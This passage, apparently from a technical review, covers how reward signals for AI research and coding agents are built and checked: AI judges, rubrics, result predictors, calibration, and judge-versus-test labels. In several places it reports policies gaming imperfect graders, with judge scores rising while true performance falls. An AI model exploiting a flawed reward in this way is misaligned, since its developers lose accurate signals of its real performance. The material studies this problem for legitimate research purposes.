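Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. Its biology version chose the scientist's preferred hypothesis in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, beating the best direct-comparison judge by three to eight percentage points. They also found that conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but this is only a rough benchmark because those reviewers were judging finished papers, mostly in other fields.

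So human labels can teach a reward model something that prompting doesn't, but they also pass on human biases. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and the reward model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses. A hypothesis's probability of being true also affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. A policy trained to please them might learn to propose safe variations on their existing work.

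### Judges checked against known results

Comparing AI judges with people can't show who is right, so Yang and Shi used two public benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, for which other researchers had already run every experiment. NAS-Bench-201 records how well each network in a fixed family classifies images, and HPOBench records results for 30,000 settings of a simpler network.

Each hypothesis claimed that a change to a network has a larger or smaller effect under a certain condition, for example that adding a particular operation helps less when another connection is missing. On NAS-Bench-201, a claim counted as true if the difference was at least two percentage points in the stated direction on all three image datasets. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims met this standard. On HPOBench, 41 of 296 claims were true.

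Four models rated every possible claim without seeing any results. For each change and condition, they gave probabilities that the effect would be higher, lower or not consistently different. Yang and Shi measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing).

| Judge | NAS-Bench-201 | HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
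| GPT-6 Astra | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence for judge labels in machine learning, at least from the strongest models. The main doubt is that both benchmarks are public, so the models may have learned the results in training. The claims are also much narrower than ordinary research ideas.

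A judge can also be accurate across all possible claims but much less useful on the ones a policy writes. Sonnet's AUC was 0.71 over all of NAS-Bench-201 but only 0.51 on pools of claims that Sonnet had proposed, presumably because those pools lacked the obviously false claims. Training mostly compares outputs from the same policy, so the lower figure is more relevant.

#### Asking the right question

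Yang and Shi's first prompt asked only for the probability that an effect would be higher, and they took the rest as the probability that it would be lower. This mistake counted "no difference" as "lower". On HPOBench, the same claim can often be worded in two ways, and between 41 and 60 of 60 such claims came out as surprising in one wording and expected in the other. When Yang and Shi asked about all three outcomes, the typical gap between the two wordings fell to 3 percentage points. By then the mistake had produced a false result that passed three preregistered stages.

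Rajwal and colleagues also found that the way a model's judgement is obtained matters. For each of 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines, they mixed the paper's real hypothesis with 15 incorrect ones. When prompted to rank them, GPT-5 put the real one first for 16.6% of papers, against about 6% by chance. They also scored each hypothesis by how probable its words were to seven smaller models, without asking for a verdict, and the real one came first 33.0% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two methods used different models, as GPT-5's word probabilities weren't available. A hypothesis can also score well because it is familiar, or because the paper was in the training data.

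#### Letting a model select its own claims

The main preregistered result in Yang and Shi's study concerns selection. Sonnet wrote 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201. A separate call then told it to keep 10, choosing those that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Yang and Shi scored the chosen claims by

excess truth = Σ(T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. π is the probability that a panel of other models gave the claim, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. A true claim that the panel put at 0.3 earns 0.7, and a false one that it put at 0.9 costs 0.9.

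Selection raised excess truth by 1.77 per ten claims compared with asking Sonnet for ten claims, and raised the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. An instruction to keep the claims most likely to be true produced no gain in excess truth.

It isn't clear how Sonnet chose which claims to keep. As instructed, it was more likely to keep claims that the panel doubted, but it didn't favor claims that it rated as likely itself. When Yang and Shi separately asked it how likely the claims were, it rated 27% of the kept claims at least 55% likely, against 45% of the rejected ones.

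The evidence is narrower than these averages suggest. The same claims recurred across runs, and leaving out the ten claims that contributed most reduced the gain to 0.07. Yang and Shi confirmed the result only for Sonnet on this benchmark. The result suggests that a second, separate judgement can improve a model's proposals, but not that it usually will.

#### Rating novelty and quality

Opus also rated whole sets of claims for novelty and quality, which is closer to how developers usually use AI judges. In an early test of 72 sets, those with higher novelty ratings contained claims that the panel thought less likely, and those with higher quality ratings contained more claims that were true, with a correlation of 0.53.

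Individual ratings were unreliable, though. When Opus rated the same sets again, the correlation between the two ratings ranged from −0.22 to 0.62 across the groups of runs. Only the averages over many sets were stable. When Yang and Shi had an optimiser rewrite the instructions for proposing claims to raise the ratings, the ratings went up but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

The study therefore supports asking a strong model how likely a specific, checkable result is, and testing its answers on cases where the result is known. It gives much less support to training on a general rating of novelty and quality.

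### Replacing a general opinion with a checklist

Rubrics try to make judgement more objective by dividing it into specific checks. Goel and colleagues used them to train a model to write research plans, in four steps:

1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts a research goal, along with requirements that a good plan should meet. Another model keeps the best ten.
2. The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan.
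3. A frozen copy of the original policy grades the plan with the rubric in view. A requirement counts as met only if that part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
4. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or breaks the required format.

A plan that meets seven of its ten requirements gets 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The grader is no more capable than the policy was at the start of training, but it has an answer sheet, and checking a plan against an answer sheet is easier than writing the plan.

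Both parts of the checklist, the general guidelines and the paper-specific requirements, contributed. In a test with a smaller policy, the model trained with both met 29.7% of requirements according to Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader. This fell to 20.9% with only the general guidelines and 19.8% with only the paper-specific requirements.

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing the model's plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. The later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok-4-Thinking for 59.6% of goals.

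However, the experts found the trained model's plans less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36.4% of the time. The grader was poor at spotting unnecessary cost and effort, even though efficiency was one of its seven guidelines. Late in training, the scores it gave kept rising after the stronger grader's scores had stopped improving, so Goel and colleagues used an earlier version of the model.

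A checklist doesn't remove disagreement either. When three frontier models compared the same plans under the experts' guidelines, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rubric also favours the approach of the paper it came from. One research goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric required the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions, which wasn't part of the stated goal. A good plan that used another method would lose that point.

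The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research outcomes in 73.4% of comparisons, but nobody carried out the plans. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* found that such expectations predicted results poorly.

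## The case for learning from past runs to score new proposals

A third approach is to train a reward model to predict experiment results, using either new runs or published results. The model can then score new proposals without anyone running them. Scoring a proposal this way takes about as little compute as asking an AI judge.

Learning from past runs only works if patterns in old results also hold for new proposals. A reward model that has learned which changes helped last year's language models may be no use for scoring an idea unlike any of those changes. The policy also keeps producing new kinds of proposal as it trains, so developers may have to update the reward model with results from new runs.

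### Turning published results into training pairs

The main danger in building the training data is *leakage*, which is any route by which a model can find the answer without judging the idea. A description might mention how well the method did, for example, or the model might have read the paper during its original training. Wen and colleagues built their 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs in six steps, several of them meant to prevent this:

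1. They collected papers from AI conferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and their scores.
2. The same model described each method, with instructions to leave out all results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfavourably, so the descriptions of rivals came from the papers that had introduced them.
3. They paired methods only within a single paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
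4. They split the pairs by date. The original training data of GPT-4.1, the model they fine-tuned, ended on June 1, 2024, so every test pair had at least one idea published after that. The tool for finding related papers returned only earlier ones.
5. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers and fixed or removed faulty ones. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common fault was to treat a metric as better when higher although it is better when lower, which can reverse a label. Nobody checked the training pairs this way.
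6. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name the winner, and counted a prediction only if it was right in both orders.

Mule and colleagues took their 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks, and two of their choices make the results harder to interpret. They paired methods from different papers, so a method may have won because its team used a larger model or more data. They also split the pairs by idea, not by date, so the training and test sets share no ideas but cover the same years. The test therefore measures whether a model can predict other results from the years covered by its training data, which is easier than predicting next year's results.

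### Predicting which research idea wins

With the best of ten prompts and the same search tool, the untuned GPT-4.1 got between 51% and 52% of Wen and colleagues' test pairs right. Fine-tuning on past results raised this to 77%. Part of the gain may come from giving the same answer more often when the order of a pair changes. A model that guesses at random would score 25% if it guessed again for each order, and 50% if it kept its first guess. Since consistency alone can't take a guessing model above 50%, most of the rise to 77% must come from picking winners better.

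Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, to predict the winner in each of 45 pairs. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. Using the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have given 27. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. With so few pairs, the system's lead could be partly luck. Still, there is little sign here that experts can pick winners from descriptions.

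The most relevant test for a reward model used unpublished ideas about prompting, half of them written by an AI agent. Researchers appear to have already carried out these ideas for *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties. The system picked the better performer in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline might be harder to beat than coin flips, since many new ideas fail.

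An untuned GPT-5 scored 61.1% on Mule and colleagues' language-task pairs, well below both the plain predictor (77.1%) and the reasoning judge. Both trained models started from Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run with little compute. The plain predictor's accuracy rose from 71% on the closest pairs to about 85% on pairs with larger differences, as expected if it had learned something about quality. GPT-5's accuracy fell slightly, from 62% on the closest pairs to 56% on those with the largest differences.

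This lead almost disappeared on 705 pairs from leaderboards outside language processing, with papers dated 2024 or later. GPT-5 scored 46.0%, level with the plain predictor and about two points behind the reasoning judge. The test was also harder because it included pairs with very small differences, but a developer scoring ideas in a new field still can't assume that a predictor trained in another field will beat a good general-purpose judge. Evidence for transfer is better when the topics are closer. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best of the small models scored 67.5% without further training.

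### Is a trained predictor against an untuned judge a fair test?

These comparisons are between a model trained on thousands of answers and a judge that is only given a prompt. Training teaches the model how results tend to turn out, but also to ignore the order of the ideas and to recognise the kinds of method that papers report as winners. The gap between the two therefore measures the whole benefit of training for the task, only part of which comes from the source of the labels.

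To compare the two kinds of labels, a developer would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs, one with the recorded winners as labels and the other with a judge's verdicts. Both copies would then predict new results. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues did this.

Practice with the task doesn't fully explain the result, though. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that ended in the right answer. That version had as much practice with the format but scored only 48%. The base model matters too. Training on the same outcome labels raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo from 45.0% to only 53.7%.

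The untuned judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Without training on results, GPT-6 Astra did well on Yang and Shi's narrower claims about networks, so newer base models may already have some of the ability that fine-tuning added in 2025.

#### Published results are a selected sample

Researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baseline, and they often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. A predictor trained on papers could therefore do well by identifying which method the paper proposes.

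Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea had little effect. They also had a language model suggest surface differences between the ideas the system chose and those it rejected, such as heavier use of mathematics. They tested 289 of these features. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5% when it wasn't. The system seems to rely on such features a little, but it can usually pick the winner without them.

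These checks can't add unpublished failures to the training data. In Si and colleagues' search, most kinds of ideas did worse than changing nothing. Conference papers include few such ideas, but a reward model trained on those papers would have to score many of them if it were guiding a policy. The lower accuracy on unpublished ideas is consistent with this problem, though 33 pairs are too few to show that selective publication caused it.

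### Choosing which programs to run

Agents that write machine-learning programs log every attempt, including the failures, so their execution logs avoid much of this selection. Developers could also use a predictor immediately to choose which of an agent's programs to run first, because a program that the agent writes in minutes can take hours to run.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested how well untuned models can predict which of two programs will score higher. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 working programs that two agents had written for 26 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past data-science competitions. For each pair, a model read both programs and a report on the data before choosing. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program.

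Adding the report on the data raised accuracy on a smaller set of pairs from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3%. The gain disappeared when the report described the wrong data. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 wrote a script to examine the data, a person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 summarized the output.

This study used execution labels only to test the predictors, so its figures are a baseline for trained reward models to beat. Running a program produces a validation score, measured on part of the training data, but the competition ranks programs on hidden test data. Choosing the program with the better validation score was right only 72.2% of the time, 22 percentage points better than guessing. Reading the programs without running them gains 11.5 points over guessing, about half as much, but takes seconds instead of hours. Random variation between runs also limits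 the measured accuracy of any predictor.

Choosing among more than two programs is harder. When DeepSeek ranked five at a time, it put the best one first in 31.1% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Zheng and colleagues then built the predictor into an agent. At each improvement step, the agent writes ten candidate programs and the predictor compares them in pairs. The agent relies only on verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, then runs the winner and builds on the real result. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time the original agent needed, and considered 3.2 times as many programs. The share of human competitors it beat rose by 6%. The test was small, with three runs on each task, but the design limits the damage from a bad prediction because the agent records only scores from programs it has run.

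#### Putting past results in the prompt

A model can also learn from past runs without training. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step, and ran only the winner of a knockout tournament judged by an untuned Qwen3.6-27B. The judge also saw earlier programs from the same search and their scores.

The test used 20 machine-learning tasks and gave each attempt 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 is the worst result that any agent achieved, and 1 is the best published result. Choosing candidates at random gave an average score of 0.684, and choosing them by tournament raised it to 0.711. Running all 15 candidates each time would have reached 0.748, ignoring the extra compute, so the judge achieved about 40% of the possible gain. The guided agent matched the unguided agent's final score after 14.9 hours.

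A second version also ran a five-minute pilot experiment before most choices, usually on less data or with shorter training. It reached 0.729, achieving about 70% of the possible gain. With either version, a guided run beat an unguided run on the same task only about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely excluded 50%.

Pilot runs made more difference in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches. Three untuned frontier models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading. Accuracy rose to 79% with a five-minute pilot and 84% with a four-hour pilot. Foster and colleagues found that pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample, and that leaving out the program's learning-rate schedule made the results much less informative. A short pilot can therefore improve accuracy more than a lot of extra reading, provided it keeps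 the parts of the program that determine how well it works.

#### Predicting the output of a run

A score shows which program is likely to be better, but not what an agent should fix. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict everything a program would print if it ran, including error messages, training progress and the validation score. The training data came from 497,056 logged runs on 17 MLE-bench tasks. More than half of the programs had crashed, and another 7% had run out of time.

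On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best untuned model. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the true score in 78.1% of cases, but always predicting a typical score for the task would have done so in 55.2%. On three tasks left out of training, the output match rate fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the untuned model. As with research ideas, much of the advantage depended on training on similar cases.

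The agent uses a *confidence gate* to decide when to trust a prediction. Before predicting a program's output, the model predicts how the run will end, for example cleanly or with a particular type of error. The probability it gives to that ending is its confidence. The agent writes four candidate programs and uses their predicted outputs to choose one. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent runs the chosen program. Otherwise it uses the predicted output in place of a real one.

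The threshold depends on what the model predicts. Crashes usually take seconds, so the agent can check many predicted crashes. Successful runs are long, so it skips more of the programs predicted to succeed. It skips every program predicted to time out. If a program is predicted to beat the best score so far, the agent always runs it, because the final submission needs a real result.

Ko and colleagues tested five ways of using the predictions, with three runs on each task. Without the gate, the average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd, although only the best method's gain was clearly larger than the noise. Adding the gate cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40%, with about equally good results. In a separate test of one method, the gate used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random and achieved similar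 final results, so the confidence scores were useful for choosing which predictions to check.

### Training on test results for code

Reward models trained on past results have their best record as training rewards in coding. Zhu and colleagues built the preference pairs for CodeScaler from 24,000 programming problems with carefully checked tests. They trained a policy on these problems, using the tests as its reward, and kept the programs it wrote during training, which ranged from poor early attempts to good late ones. They then paired passing programs with failing ones. They also included correct-looking programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so that the reward model had to check whether a program answered the question.

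The quality of the tests affected the policy. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on results from KodCode, a collection whose tests are machine-written, then trained a policy with each reward model on the same third set of problems. The policy trained with the original CodeScaler did better on all three benchmarks reported. The largest difference was on CodeForces, where it scored 15.95 against 11.58. Loosening the labels, so that a program counted as good after passing 70% of its tests, also lowered the resulting policy's average over four benchmarks, from 38.56 to 37.94.

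CodeScaler outperformed test-based reward in every comparison of averages, usually by one or two points. This is encouraging, but its largest advantage, 4.23 points with the 14-billion-parameter policy, came from training on the same problems that had supplied its labels. On two collections of problems with machine-written tests, its advantage with that policy was 1.71 and 2.18 points. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the advantage was between 0.64 and 1.72 points across all three collections.

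Two other reward models gave worse results than the tests when Zhu and colleagues used them in the same way. On the original problems, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 37.01 with test results, 33.19 with a reward model made for code and 29.33 with a general-purpose one. To improve on test results, a more finely graded learned score must therefore also rank programs correctly, and the policy must not be able to raise it with broken code.

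### Ranking, calibration and training

Developers often test a reward model by letting it choose the best of several outputs. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that this check can miss serious faults. They trained reward models to read a coding agent's whole attempt at a real software problem and predict whether the tests would pass. Two early versions raised the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when each picked the best of 32 attempts. But when each was used as the reward for training, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

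A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy writes four programs, two correct and two incorrect, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | Correct program 1 | Correct program 2 | Incorrect program 1 | Incorrect program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward model B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both reward models choose the first correct program, so they are equally good at selection. But in GRPO, every score affects training. B's scores average 0.65, so training would make both incorrect programs more likely and the second correct one less likely. This fault lowers B's AUC. Model A ranks a correct program above an incorrect one in all four possible comparisons, for an AUC of 1, while B does so in two, for an AUC of 0.5. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, the AUCs of the two reward models differed by 0.095.

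The other property they measured is *calibration*, which is how well scores match real success rates. If a reward model is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts that it scores at 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × |success rate − average score|

To compute calibration error, a developer sorts outputs into groups with similar scores, usually ten, and finds the gap between each group's average score and its success rate. The error is the sum of these gaps, each weighted by the group's share of the outputs. Suppose a reward model scores 60 programs at 0.9, of which 36 work, and 40 programs at 0.2, of which 8 work. The first group has a success rate of 60%, a gap of 0.3, and the second has no gap, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that worked well in training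 had about a third of the calibration error of the one that failed.

A calibrated score doesn't necessarily give the policy the same average update as the true labels would, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If 30% of a policy's programs are correct, a reward model that scores every program 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it because every program gets the same score.

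Some calibration errors are also harmless in training. For example, adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing in GRPO. Errors are harmful when they differ between outputs for the same task, such as when only long programs have their scores raised. Full calibration matters most when an agent uses a score to decide whether to run something. If the agent skips every run with a predicted success rate above 90%, more than 90% of the skipped runs should be ones that would have succeeded.

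Shum and colleagues compared four rewards for training a coding agent. The best combined test results with scores from their finished reward model, SWE-RM. An attempt that passed its tests got 1 plus SWE-RM's score, and a completed attempt that failed got only the score. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it could rank attempts with the same test result but couldn't rank a failure above a pass. The agent solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained with the combined reward and 51.8% when trained with test results alone.

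On four other software benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests alone. A poorly calibrated reward model did far worse, scoring 15.0% on Terminal Bench against 31.3% for SWE-RM. But that model had learned from 5,000 attempts instead of about 100,000, and its AUC, a measure of ranking, was also lower. The experiment shows that a reward model can seem adequate for selecting attempts and still give poor results when used for training, but it doesn't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor ranking.

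### When does a reward model pay for itself?

The saving depends on how many runs a developer must pay for before the reward model is useful, and on how many it replaces afterwards. Let c be the cost of a run, p the cost of a prediction, N the number of labelled runs and T the cost of training the reward model. Suppose the developer then scores M new proposals and runs a share v of them to check the most promising. Running every new proposal would cost M·c. With the reward model, the total is N·c + T + M·(p + v·c), which is lower when

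M > (N·c + T) / ((1 − v)·c − p)

If training and predictions take little compute compared with runs, this is roughly M > N/(1 − v). In the nanoGPT experiments, one run uses about 3.3 GPU-hours, so labelling 6,000 runs would take about 20,000 GPU-hours. If the developer then ran only the top tenth of new proposals, the reward model would start to save compute after about 6,700 proposals. That is about 52 rounds of training at the 128 proposals per round that Si and colleagues used, so a short project would end before the reward model saved any compute.

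A large set of pairs can require relatively few runs, because each run can appear in many pairs. Zheng and colleagues made 18,438 pairs from only 895 programs. But these pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of pairs from separate runs.

The formula also assumes that a prediction is as useful as the run it replaces. This is close to true when the reward model is confident and right that a program will crash, since the agent would have discarded the program after running it. It is much less true when two programs are nearly equal, because even a full run often ranks the worse one higher. A developer can count a prediction as replacing a run only when the run's result would rarely have changed the decision.

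The number of labels needed varies with the task. In Shum and colleagues' work on software agents, reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate was another chance to give a wrong attempt a very high score. Selection improved up to about 25,000 labels and then levelled off, but calibration kept improving. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 labels to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A developer who wants a training reward may therefore need more labels than one who only wants to pick the best output. The team had to collect more than 400,000 attempts to get 100,000 usable ones.

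MLE-World needed almost 500,000 runs, and one of its methods saved about four hours of running time per 12-hour search compared with the original agent. If the logged runs averaged one minute each, collecting them would have taken about 8,300 hours, and it would take about 2,100 searches to save that much time. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits developers who already have a large store of logs. Those developers don't need to collect new runs, and neither do researchers who train on results published in conference papers.

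For ordinary code, a reward model saves time mainly by avoiding the need to write tests. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on 467 CodeForces problems with eight candidate programs each, CodeScaler took 146 seconds to score the candidates. Running eight tests on each candidate took 517 seconds, and generating those tests took another 979. If good tests had already existed, CodeScaler would have saved only 371 seconds. A reward model is more useful for problems without tests, although adding 20,000 such problems to CodeScaler's training set raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average by only about one point, from 38.56 to 39.60.

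A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether training a reward model is worth the money. Foster and colleagues didn't have to pay for labelled runs for their judge, because the past scores in its prompt came from the search it was guiding. Its predictions added only 0.66 hours to a 24-hour search and saved about nine hours of running time. A reward model trained on thousands of runs should have to beat a judge like that, with the same past results in the judge's prompt, to justify the price of its labels.

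## What changes when execution labels are swapped for judge labels

The cleanest way to compare two sources of labels is to train the same model twice on the same outputs and change only the labels. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for code in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. They trained a policy on labels from unit tests, which check one function at a time, then repeated the training with identical settings on GPT-5.4 mini's labels for the same functions. The policy trained on the judge's labels did worse on five of seven benchmarks, the same on one and slightly better on one.

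The method trains the policy directly on the labels, with no separate reward model, so the results show what bad labels do to a policy but not how well a reward model would learn from them.

### One set of functions, two sets of labels

The training data came from programming problems with known solutions. Nechnech and colleagues prepared it in four steps:

1. A coding model rewrote each known solution as several separate functions. The team kept only the rewrites that still passed the problem's tests.
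2. The same model chose inputs for testing each function, and running the known solution on those inputs gave the expected answers.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, received an outline of the program and filled in the functions, eight times per problem.
4. The problem's own tests gave each finished program a pass or a fail. To label a single function, the team put it into the known solution in place of the original and ran its unit tests. Functions without a usable test got no label.

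They trained with a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each output, not a preference pair. Its losses are

good output: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

bad output: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here r is the log of the ratio between the output's probability under the policy and its probability under the original model, z is a reference level for how far the policy has drifted overall, and β sets the sensitivity. Training raises r for good outputs and lowers it for bad ones. Nechnech and colleagues add a loss of the same form, computed for each function and averaged over the program's functions.

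A wrong function label can therefore work against the program's label. At the start of training, the label of a working program with three correct functions gives every token a push of 1 towards higher probability, and each function's own label adds or subtracts 1/3. A correct function gets a total push of 4/3 with the right label and 2/3 with the wrong one. If the program fails because of another function, the correct function gets −2/3 with the right label and −4/3 with the wrong one.

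GPT-5.4 mini replaced execution as the source of function labels by reading each function with its unit tests and predicting whether it would pass them all. Labels for whole programs still came from execution. The swap saved very little compute because the judge also needed the tests. Writing them took 43 of the 78 GPU-hours used to prepare the data, while running them needed only CPUs.

On a sample of 88,469 functions, about half of which had passed, the judge agreed with the tests 73.2% of the time. It agreed on 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. If the tests are right, the judge's false-positive rate is 5.9% and its false-negative rate is 47.8%, so

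J = 1 − 0.059 − 0.478 = 0.463

The overall agreement overstates the judge's accuracy in training, where about 2.5 functions passed for every one that failed. At that ratio, agreement with the execution labels drops to about 64%, below the 71% that labelling every function a pass would reach. More than half of the judge's fail labels would be wrong, although 96% of its pass labels would be right.

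These are the scores after training, as the percentage of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Original model | Program labels only | With function labels from tests | With function labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| MBPP | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| MBPP+ | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| BigCodeBench Full | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 35.4 |
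| BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

On the two hardest benchmarks, BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench, adding the judge's function labels gave worse results than using no function labels. On BigCodeBench Hard, the resulting policy scored slightly lower than the model it started from.

The fall from 12.8% to 9.5% is a difference of only five problems, because BigCodeBench Hard has 148. Nechnech and colleagues repeated the training on test labels with three seeds and got 12.8% each time, which suggests that the difference is more than chance. But they report only one run with judge labels, so it is unclear how much that result would vary.

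A J of 0.463 is well above zero, and according to Rad and colleagues' analysis, random errors at that level should slow training without reversing it. Their analysis is for GRPO and may not carry over to KTO, but the more likely problem is that the judge's errors weren't random. If it tended to reject correct functions of a particular kind, such as long or unusual ones, the policy would learn to avoid writing them. The agreement figures can't confirm this because they include only the number of rejected functions, not what those functions had in common.

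The result also comes from only one small judge, which was prompted to give the label first and then a one-sentence reason. A stronger model, or one that worked through each test before answering, might have made far fewer mistakes.

### Were the tests right?

Because the judge's task was to predict the test results, every disagreement with them is a mistake by definition. But training labels should reflect whether the function is correct, which is slightly different, because a weak test can pass a faulty function. In one example from Nechnech and colleagues, the only test for a function about pairs of shoes used an empty list, and the function passed even though it was wrong.

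They measured how often the tests miss errors by planting small bugs in functions known to be correct, such as reversing a comparison or changing a constant. The tests rejected 92.6% of 27,958 altered functions. A few of the functions that passed may have behaved exactly like the originals, so the tests may be slightly better than this figure suggests. But a policy's own mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones.

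Test errors of this size can't explain much of the disagreement with the judge. If the tests miss 7.4% of faulty functions, about 80 of every 2,500 functions that pass would be faulty, or 3%. The judge rejected 48% of the functions that passed, so even if it caught every hidden fault, nearly all of those rejections would still be wrong.

The other check was a repair test on failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions. Nechnech and colleagues replaced the failing functions with versions from the known solution and ran the problem's tests again. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

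This is strong evidence that the fail labels pointed to real faults, but weaker evidence that the pass labels were right. When the team replaced only functions that had passed, the failing ones stayed in place, so the program would usually have failed again whether or not the pass labels were right. The quarter of programs that stayed broken probably had further faults in functions that had passed or had no tests.

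Neither check covers correct functions that the tests reject. The expected answers came from one known solution, and the prompt for writing tests called for edge cases such as empty lists and negative numbers. A correct function could fail by differing from the known solution on an input that never occurs in the problem. The team did find that 89.4% of the time, a function got the same label whether it was tested inside the policy's own program or inside the known solution, so the labels don't depend heavily on the surrounding code.

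### Judges that supply the reward

A judge can also replace the tests during reinforcement learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of each problem's three tests that the program passed. In two further runs, a language model read the program and the tests and predicted each result, and its predictions replaced the real ones. All the policies then faced real tests on 90 other problems:

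| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | – |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Predictions from a 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Predictions from a 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the larger judge, the final score was 0.015 below the score with real tests. Four runs with real tests had a standard deviation of 0.013, so this gap could be chance. With the smaller judge, the policy improved early and then got worse, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but ordinary variation between seeds is too small to explain the gap between the two.

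The small judge was too lenient, whereas GPT-5.4 mini was too strict. Both judges in this experiment recognised more than 90% of real passes, but the small one's approvals were wrong more often. Part of the difference between these two judges may be circular, because a policy that writes worse code gives its judge more chances to approve something wrong. Separating the judge's effect from the policy's would require testing both judges on the same programs, which Plesner and colleagues didn't do.

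In both swaps, the judge had an unusually well-defined task, because it could see the tests and there was a definite right answer. The good result with the 30-billion-parameter judge is therefore encouraging for code that already has tests but is slow or risky to run. It is less relevant to problems without tests, where developers have the most reason to use a judge.

### Broken programs with high scores

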